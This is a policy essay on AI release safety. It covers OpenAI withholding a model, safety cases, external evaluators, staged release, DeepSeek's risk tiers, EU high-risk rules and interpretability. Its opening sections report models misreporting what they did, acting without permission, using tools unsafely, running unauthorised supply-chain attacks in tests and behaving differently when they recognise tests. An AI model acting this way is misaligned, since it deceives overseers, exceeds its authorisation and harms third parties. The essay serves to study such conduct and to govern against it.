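On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a closed model, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October.

OpenAI shelved the model because of how it behaved in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not always tell users accurately what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mint reports that the model had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. Training that makes a model more persistent may also make it more likely to work around a restriction,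 so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against that risk.

OpenAI could have released Astra 6.1 and tried to patch it later. It chose not to, which supports the view that developers owe alignment work before release even when the weights are closed. But the decision may not have been hard. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman called it part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. OpenAI also hopes to train the same base model further, so it has not lost its whole investment. The company might find it harder to hold back a model that customers liked and whose faults they couldn't see.

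The safety team judged GPT-6.1 Astra partly by comparing it with GPT-6 Astra. That comparison is useful only if the earlier model was good enough, and the evidence on that conflicts. In OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. The institute simulated one kind of situation, so both findings could be right. Still, a customer who had read only OpenAI's results would have missed an important exception.

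Developers who keep their weights closed can at least check their tests against real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what OpenAI expected. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. If these findings hold more widely, such tests are more useful for comparing two models' behavior than for predicting how often either will misbehave.

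### Safety cases and outside checks

On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A safety-case rule stops work unless the developer can explain why continuing is safe, whereas an ordinary testing rule lets work continue unless a test reveals a problem.

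OpenAI thinks every developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make it harder to argue that an AI model is safe than to argue the same for an aircraft or nuclear plant.

In its draft guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to avoid rewarding a model for cheating in training, to track whether it recognises that it is being tested, and to block further work if that recognition passes a set level. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety, would each have a veto. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

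The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not a model's later use by employees or customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

All these reviewers work for OpenAI or sit on its board. The company's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, its leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI also tested and rejected GPT-6.1 Astra itself. The rejection is reassuring about that one decision, but outsiders would learn much less about a model that passed when it shouldn't have. In August, OpenAI paused some work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to carry on, according to Axios'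 *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Without a common standard, outsiders couldn't tell which company had judged its position better.

OpenAI gave outsiders closer access in November, when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four firms can see unreleased models, training data and source code where their work requires it. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

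Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. thezvi thinks the evaluators are a good choice but that their access falls short of what Altman promised in September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

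### Staged release

A developer that wants to publish weights can first use the advantages of hosting through a staged release, in which it widens access step by step and decides at each step whether to go further. Thinking Machines Lab proposes several stages, which need not come in a fixed order or end with public weights.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still take back | What it may miss |
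|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for selected defenders | Which systems the model can attack, so that their owners can patch them | All access | Misuse, because it chose trustworthy users |
| Monitored public access | How people misuse the model and which safeguards fail | All future access | Attackers who wait for the weights |
| Hosted fine-tuning | How customisation changes the model and what abilities it can add | The customised versions | Training methods the service doesn't offer |
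| Access to the model's internals for vetted researchers | How easily safeguards come off and what the model can do without them | Access, if the weights stay on controlled machines | Ideas from researchers it didn't invite |
| Public weights | Whatever outsiders choose to report | Nothing | Most private use |

The lab compares early access for defenders to private reporting of software flaws. Fine-tuning access lets defenders build better tools. For example, the winning team in a US government cybersecurity contest fine-tuned a model to find and repair vulnerabilities.

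A trial with selected users provides little evidence about misuse, even if no one misuses the model during it. Suppose one user in 100,000 would attempt something seriously dangerous. A trial with 1,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including such a person, even if the developer picked them at random. A monitored service with a million users would include about ten. Some of those ten might behave until they could download the weights, so even a large trial can't prove that publication is safe.

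The other difficulty is how little time defenders have. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Defenders can't patch much in a few days, but OpenAI kept the strongest cyber features for a small group of trusted testers, which gives defenders longer to prepare for the worst danger.

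A slower release loses value in a different way. If a developer spent two months on each of the four hosted or restricted stages, it would publish the weights after eight months. Open models follow closed ones closely in cyber abilities, so attackers might by then have something as good. Publication would then add less risk, but defenders would also have lost the head start that the earlier stages were meant to give them. Thinking Machines Lab therefore wants the stages to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still useful.

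Evidence about one version may not apply to the next. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model turned out to be less honest about its work. A developer that had spent a month watching customers use the older model would still have had to test the newer one from the beginning.

Thinking Machines Lab has not settled what evidence should justify each step or what should stop the process. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers update their risk assessments at each major stage before deciding whether to proceed. Developers could also write down the conditions for stopping before the first stage begins, when fewer customers are waiting for the next stage.

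## How rigour should rise with the sensitivity of use

During a staged release, a developer can learn how people use its model, but only after some of them have it. Most of the safety work has to happen before then, when nobody knows whether a hospital, a bank or a schoolteacher will download the model. Yet the harm a mistake causes depends mostly on how the model is used. An invented detail might be only a nuisance in a party invitation but could lead to the wrong treatment if it is an allergy in a patient's record.

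The developer can still set a sensible minimum. It should do as much alignment and interpretability work as the worst foreseeable harm requires when nobody downstream could prevent that harm, as with help in making a biological weapon. It owes more work for any sensitive use that it advertises or knows to be common. But only a particular hospital can determine whether the model works there.

Companies, governments and researchers have proposed scaling safety duties in several ways.

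| What the duty depends on | Whether the developer knows it before release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model can do in dangerous subjects | Largely, from tests | A weak model can still do harm in a sensitive job |
| Form of release: how much control the developer gives up | Yes | The same release covers trivial uses and grave ones |
| Use: what a mistake would do to the people affected | Only for uses it plans or can foresee | People can put a downloaded model to a new use without telling anyone |

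### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek considers both a model's capability and how it is released. In a policy summary published on 3 December 2026, the company names four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. Exame reports that DeepSeek compares each new model with rival models separately in each area. A model that trails the leaders overall but is very good at hacking would therefore still get strict treatment.

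ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out the levels as follows.

| Level | The model's ability | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The policy permits publication |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analyse the model against red lines, apply strict safeguards, test it without guardrails, get explicit approval and consider a staged release |
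| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Show and document a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

A red line is a level of risk DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Its AI ethics committee gives approval at L2, according to *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. Inc. Russia reports that if the company can't show the margin at L3, it can delay the release, publish a different version or restrict some of the model's abilities. It could meanwhile offer the full model on its own website, because it approves hosted access and downloads separately.

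This is a real change for DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that openness was an unshakeable principle even for the strongest models. The company says the policy doesn't mean it will close any particular model.

Comparing models area by area also addresses a problem that arose in 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons, while an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses this contrast to show how unevenly companies treat similar models, though it acknowledges that the benchmarks didn't measure the risk Anthropic had warned about. R1 could have been the better model overall and still had less knowledge of pathogens than Opus 4. Under the new policy, DeepSeek would have to find out how much of that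 knowledge R1 had before publishing it.

But DeepSeek would answer the question itself, since its staff place the model on the scale, its committee approves the release and its own files hold the evidence for the safety margin. According to the Bulgarian site Actualno, the company says it bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. It has also kept earlier results private. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported in 2025 that the company had evaluated these dangers internally, and that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce such findings.

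Outsiders can test DeepSeek's models. In October, Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash through the public service, with no money or special access from DeepSeek, according to Geo.tv's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun could therefore publish unfavourable results freely. But a group working this way can't see how DeepSeek calculated a safety margin, and it usually can't finish testing before the release.

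The levels also move when rivals publish new models. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 70 and DeepSeek's new model scores 60, which puts it at L2. If another company then publishes the weights of a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, although its hacking ability has not changed. If those weights are for a model that scores 70 instead, the middle level disappears, leaving everything below 70 at L1 and everything else at L3.

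DeepSeek could defend this by arguing that each release adds little marginal risk, but small increases can add up over many releases. The company could fix most of the problem by applying its red lines at every level. It would then decide how thoroughly to test a model by comparing it with rivals, and use a fixed limit to decide whether to publish the weights.

DeepSeek may also find it hard to tell where the frontier is. To place its model correctly in biology, it needs to know what the best closed models can do without their safeguards, and their developers don't always publish that. If DeepSeek underestimates the frontier, it will put its model at too strict a level, and if it overestimates the frontier, it will let the model through too easily.

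The policy would not help a patient who gets a wrong dose from an L1 model. It addresses large-scale dangers, for which grading models by capability makes sense. A company that wanted to cover hospitals and banks would need other measures too.

### Tiered access

Özcan and colleagues think most models could stay open. If a model crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could let only vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank shares health data only with approved researchers. Alternatively, it could provide a sandbox where researchers experiment with the model without receiving the weights. If none of these options is safe, the developer should not release the model.

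They do not number these tiers or set the thresholds between them. They would leave that to government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They cite two 2025 reports on AI and biology to explain why specialists are needed. The US National Academies studied specialised tools for designing proteins and similar molecules, while RAND studied general language models. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise, but RAND treated the danger as far more urgent. A government that read only one report might choose the wrong policy for the other kind of tool.

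Restricting downloads to vetted laboratories is still risky, because a single leak makes the weights public. If 500 laboratories hold copies and each has a 0.1% chance of a leak in any year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39%. A sandbox avoids this problem, although researchers can't modify the model as freely.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, try to bring use into the scale. They propose a tier for learning, with open weights, a tier for research and development, with controls that tighten as capability rises, and a tier for frontier systems that nobody may download freely. An evaluator would rate each system on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of errors in its field (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The highest rating decides:

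T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a company offers a model as a teaching aid, which would normally put it in tier 1, but tests show it is close to the frontier at hacking. Its capability rating is 3, so it goes in tier 3. The purpose a developer declares can raise a model's tier but can't lower it. Toh and Jain also count autonomy separately, so an agent that can act for long periods with little supervision may go into the top tier even if its other abilities are modest.

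The rating for consequences is harder to apply to open weights. Toh and Jain would raise a system's tier if someone deploys it in a field such as critical infrastructure. If a company publishes a small model for students and an electricity supplier later connects it to the controls of a power grid, the rating should rise to 3, but by then thousands of people have the weights. The evaluator could instead count every field in which somebody might deploy the model, but then almost any useful general model would reach tier 3, including the one for students.

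The scheme works much better if the evaluator rates the grid-control system separately from the model weights it uses. The electricity supplier can then face strict requirements without restricting the students' model.

### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act bases some of its requirements on the sensitivity of use. Alongside its rules for general-purpose models, it places duties on high-risk AI systems, which it defines mainly by their intended purpose. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its use appears on a list covering areas such as policing, recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first.

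The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs, prepare detailed documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign competent people to supervise the system. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Until then, a hospital has to rely on other law, including the law on medical devices.

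A company that turns a general assistant into a triage system becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the original developer did not intend that use. The company needs to know a good deal about the model. Under Article 25, a provider and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs.

Article 25 exempts people who give away components under a free and open-source licence, but not if the component is a general-purpose AI model. The developer of an open-weight model therefore appears to owe this help even where it is exempt from the Act's ordinary duty to inform companies that build on its model. It is hard to see how a developer could make a written agreement with every company that downloads its weights, so many of those companies will probably have to work from the model card.

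The same article gives a different kind of supplier an easy exemption. A company that sells a general AI system, such as a ready-made chatbot, and clearly says that customers must not turn it into a high-risk system need not hand over documentation to a customer that does so anyway. This is fair if the supplier means the exclusion sincerely, but less fair if it also advertises the chatbot's results on medical exams.

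China has also begun to grade AI by sector, though not in a binding way. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes a method for grading risks that regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt to their own field. A health regulator, for example, probably understands triage much better than an AI regulator does, but a developer might have to deal with a different grading method in every sector where people use its model.

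### How medical-device makers handle other people's software

Medical device makers have long built products with software written for other purposes. The international standard IEC 62304 classifies device software by the injury a failure could cause. Class A software cannot contribute to an injury, Class B software could contribute to a non-serious injury, and Class C software could contribute to serious injury or death.

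The standard uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for components that the device maker did not develop under these rules. A database program might be SOUP in both an appointment reminder and an infusion pump. Its use in the pump places no extra duties on the database's developers, but the pump maker must write down what it needs the database to do, check that the database does it, and review any list of known faults that the developers publish.

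A foundation-model developer and a hospital supplier can divide the work much as a database developer and a pump maker do, with one important difference. A pump maker can specify exactly what a database should return for a given request, but nobody can write a complete specification for "summarise this consultation", so the supplier can check only a sample of what the model might do. The supplier therefore needs more from the model's developer than a pump maker needs from a database developer. A published list of known faults, which few model cards include, would be a good start.

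Medical device law also shows how to treat a developer's statements about intended use. American regulators decide what a device is for partly from its labelling and advertising, so a company can't avoid the rules with a disclaimer that its own marketing contradicts. If a developer publishes its model's scores on medical exams to attract hospitals, a regulator could reasonably treat medical work as one of the model's intended uses.

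### Rudin's case for readable models

Some decisions may call for a model simple enough for people to read, rather than better testing of an opaque one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using such readable models when the stakes are high. She objects to the common practice of building a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one.

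If a model used to explain an opaque model matches its output 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten. If it always matches, it could replace the opaque model.

Rudin thinks that, contrary to a common assumption, readable models are usually as accurate as opaque ones when the information fits in a table with meaningful columns, such as income, age and past loans. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Florida used to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 factors, but a model with three short rules, using only age, sex and the number of past offences, predicted about as well. Rudin proposes banning the use of opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A milder version would require companies to report how well a readable model did.

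*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A readable model in the project learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. The most accurate model, a neural network, might have learned the same pattern, but nobody could read it to check, so the team chose a simpler model.

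In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues instead that patients are better served by evidence that a system is accurate than by an account of its reasoning. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it works. His argument is persuasive when the evidence comes from a trial of the system in use, but the pneumonia records were accurate and would still have misled a hospital about what to do.

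Readable models may also help people less than expected. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. A bank that adopts a readable model still has to check whether its staff catch the model's errors.

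No short list of rules can write a letter or understand a doctor's notes, which is the most obvious limit to Rudin's argument. For a loan, though, a bank can divide the work. A foundation model reads the applicant's payslips and bank statements and fills in a form, an employee checks the form against the documents, and a readable model makes the decision. The bank gets most of the convenience of a foundation model without using it to judge applicants.

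### Explaining a decision and understanding a model

Explaining one decision, such as why a company refused someone a loan, is different from interpretability research, which studies how the model works in general. A company can do either without the other.

Suppose a bank uses a foundation model to decide loan applications, and the model rejects someone who earns $38,000 a year. The bank can rerun the application with different figures. If the model approves the loan at $42,000 and changing the other figures makes no difference, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that income was the obstacle. The bank can learn this without looking inside the model, but it still doesn't know whether the model treats other applicants fairly or what it would do with an unusual application.

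The bank could also ask the model for its reasons. This is the easiest method and the least reliable, because a model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer. Tools such as circuit tracing can sometimes show whether the stated reason affected the answer, but no bank could use them on every application.

Conversely, a researcher might understand much about how the model represents income and risk and still be unable to tell this applicant anything useful. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2025, after a phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used their data to produce the score, and that a complex mathematical formula would not be enough.

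The bank has the applicant's details and made the decision, so it owes the applicant an explanation. The developer should study the model's internals because it is better placed to do so, particularly when looking for a fault that would affect every bank using the model.

### One model, four uses

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a capable general model. A charity uses the model to draft letters, a hospital to sort emergency patients by urgency, a bank to help make credit decisions, and a university to research viruses.

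A charity that uses a model to draft letters needs little beyond what a careful developer would do anyway. The model should follow instructions, avoid inventing facts and leave out personal details that don't belong in a letter. Whoever reads and signs each letter can correct most of the mistakes.

The hospital has to know how often the model would leave a critically ill patient waiting. If the hospital treats 60,000 emergency patients a year and 1% of them need immediate care, a model that misses 2% of those would miss 12 people a year. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 2%, the hospital would need to see the model handle 149 such patients correctly in a row. That would take about three months, with nurses making all the real decisions in the meantime. The developer can't run this test because the result depends on the hospital's patients, forms and staff.

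The developer can also run tests that would be wasteful for each hospital to repeat, such as tests of whether the model becomes less accurate when a note is incomplete or in another language, and whether ordinary fine-tuning makes it less likely to express uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to look for correlated failures, in which one model makes the same error in many important places at once. If 200 hospitals use the same weights, one fault could affect patients in all of them on the same day.

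For the bank, the developer can send the model a thousand loan applications twice, changing only the applicant's name, to see whether apparent ethnicity or sex affects the answer. The developer can't check whether the model's predictions match the bank's repayment records. It should also say in the documentation if it has not tested the model for credit decisions.

Virology is different because the main worry is people outside the university. The university's researchers probably work under biosafety rules and have good reasons for their questions, but anyone else who downloads the same weights gets the same knowledge, and the university can't protect the public from those who misuse it. Before release, the developer therefore has to find out how much the model could help someone determined to misuse it. If it could help them do serious harm, the developer should keep the knowledge out of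 the public version, for instance by filtering the training data, and offer the full model to vetted laboratories on its own servers. If the developer can't make the public version safe enough, it should withhold the weights.

| Use | What the developer should do before release | What only the deployer can do | What the use adds to the minimum for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Ordinary alignment work; a clear account of the model's limits | Read each letter before sending it | Nothing beyond basic reliability |
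| Hospital triage | Test for faults that many hospitals would share; repeat alignment tests after typical fine-tuning; publish known faults | Trial the model on its own patients; set an acceptable miss rate; let nurses overrule the model | Tests for rare or hidden faults that no single deployer could detect |
| Credit decisions | Test with matched applications; state what it has not tested | Compare the model with a readable one; check it against repayments; explain refusals | Basic tests for discrimination |
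| Virology research | Worst-case testing; remove dangerous knowledge or withhold the weights; check whether removed knowledge is gone or only hidden | Control who uses the model in its laboratory and for what | The strictest requirement, because no deployer can contain misuse elsewhere |

The EU's list of high-risk uses includes triage and credit but not virology research. The EU instead addresses the danger from biology through its rules for the most capable models. A developer that looked only at the list would prepare well for triage and credit but might overlook virology research, the use that should determine whether it publishes the model's weights.

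The strict minimum barely affects the charity, since a letter-writing model loses nothing useful when its developer removes detailed knowledge of pathogens. It mainly burdens the virologists, who have to apply for access to the full model. This is a real obstacle, particularly for a laboratory in a poor country with no connections to the developer. A developer that removes the knowledge should therefore make applying for access simple, and perhaps free for public laboratories.

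### Ways to connect the developer's duty to use

Only a minimum standard based on the worst foreseeable use still protects people when users lie about their plans. The standard becomes unreasonable if it covers every kind of harm. A developer that had to complete a clinical trial before anyone could use its model to write letters would probably release nothing. The minimum should therefore cover catastrophic misuse and faults in the model that deployers couldn't find themselves.

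Such a minimum also places the same duty on every developer, while the work needed to meet it rises with the model's capability, without a separate rule. A small model that can barely answer a school biology question can pass the test for biological weapons in an afternoon, but testing a model near the frontier may take months and require outside experts.

A developer's declared uses should add to its duties but never remove them. If a developer says that its model is suitable for hospitals, hospitals will rely on that, and the developer should have evidence for it. But any company can easily write "not for medical use", so Toh and Jain are right that a stated purpose should never lower a model's tier. Regulators should also consider actual use. Once a developer learns that hundreds of clinics have downloaded its model, it can no longer reasonably treat medical use as unforeseen.

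Licence restrictions have a poor record of stopping people who are willing to ignore them. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, and Özcan and colleagues recall that Chinese researchers allegedly used one for military purposes anyway. Hospitals and banks have more reason to comply because they have lawyers, auditors and reputations to protect. A developer could use its licence to require any hospital that uses the model for triage to run a trial first and report serious faults. This might well improve practice among honest users, but it doesn't reduce the danger from virology, so a developer shouldn't count it as a safeguard there.

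The most useful addition would probably be an evidence package for each sensitive sector. A package for hospitals could include test results for the exact version of the weights, the tests themselves, a list of known faults, settings for safe fine-tuning and a contact for reporting problems. A supplier building a triage system needs much of this for its own documentation under the AI Act. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving details such as security vulnerabilities to auditors and leaving them out of public documents, so a developer can be thorough without helping attackers.

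Open weights have an advantage here because a downloaded model doesn't change unless its user changes it. Evidence about that version stays valid for as long as a hospital uses it. The developer of a hosted model may replace it within a year, and the hospital then has to repeat much of its trial.

A small developer can't afford a package for every sector and may not know which sectors will matter. But once the weights are public, others can do some of the work. A group of hospitals could test a popular model together and share the results, which would cost each of them much less than testing alone. The developer would still have to supply what only it has, such as an account of the training data and the earlier versions of the model. If it seeks out hospitals as customers, it should pay for a package itself. Until someone has produced a package, a hospital that wants to use the model for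 triage should assume that nobody has tested it for that purpose.
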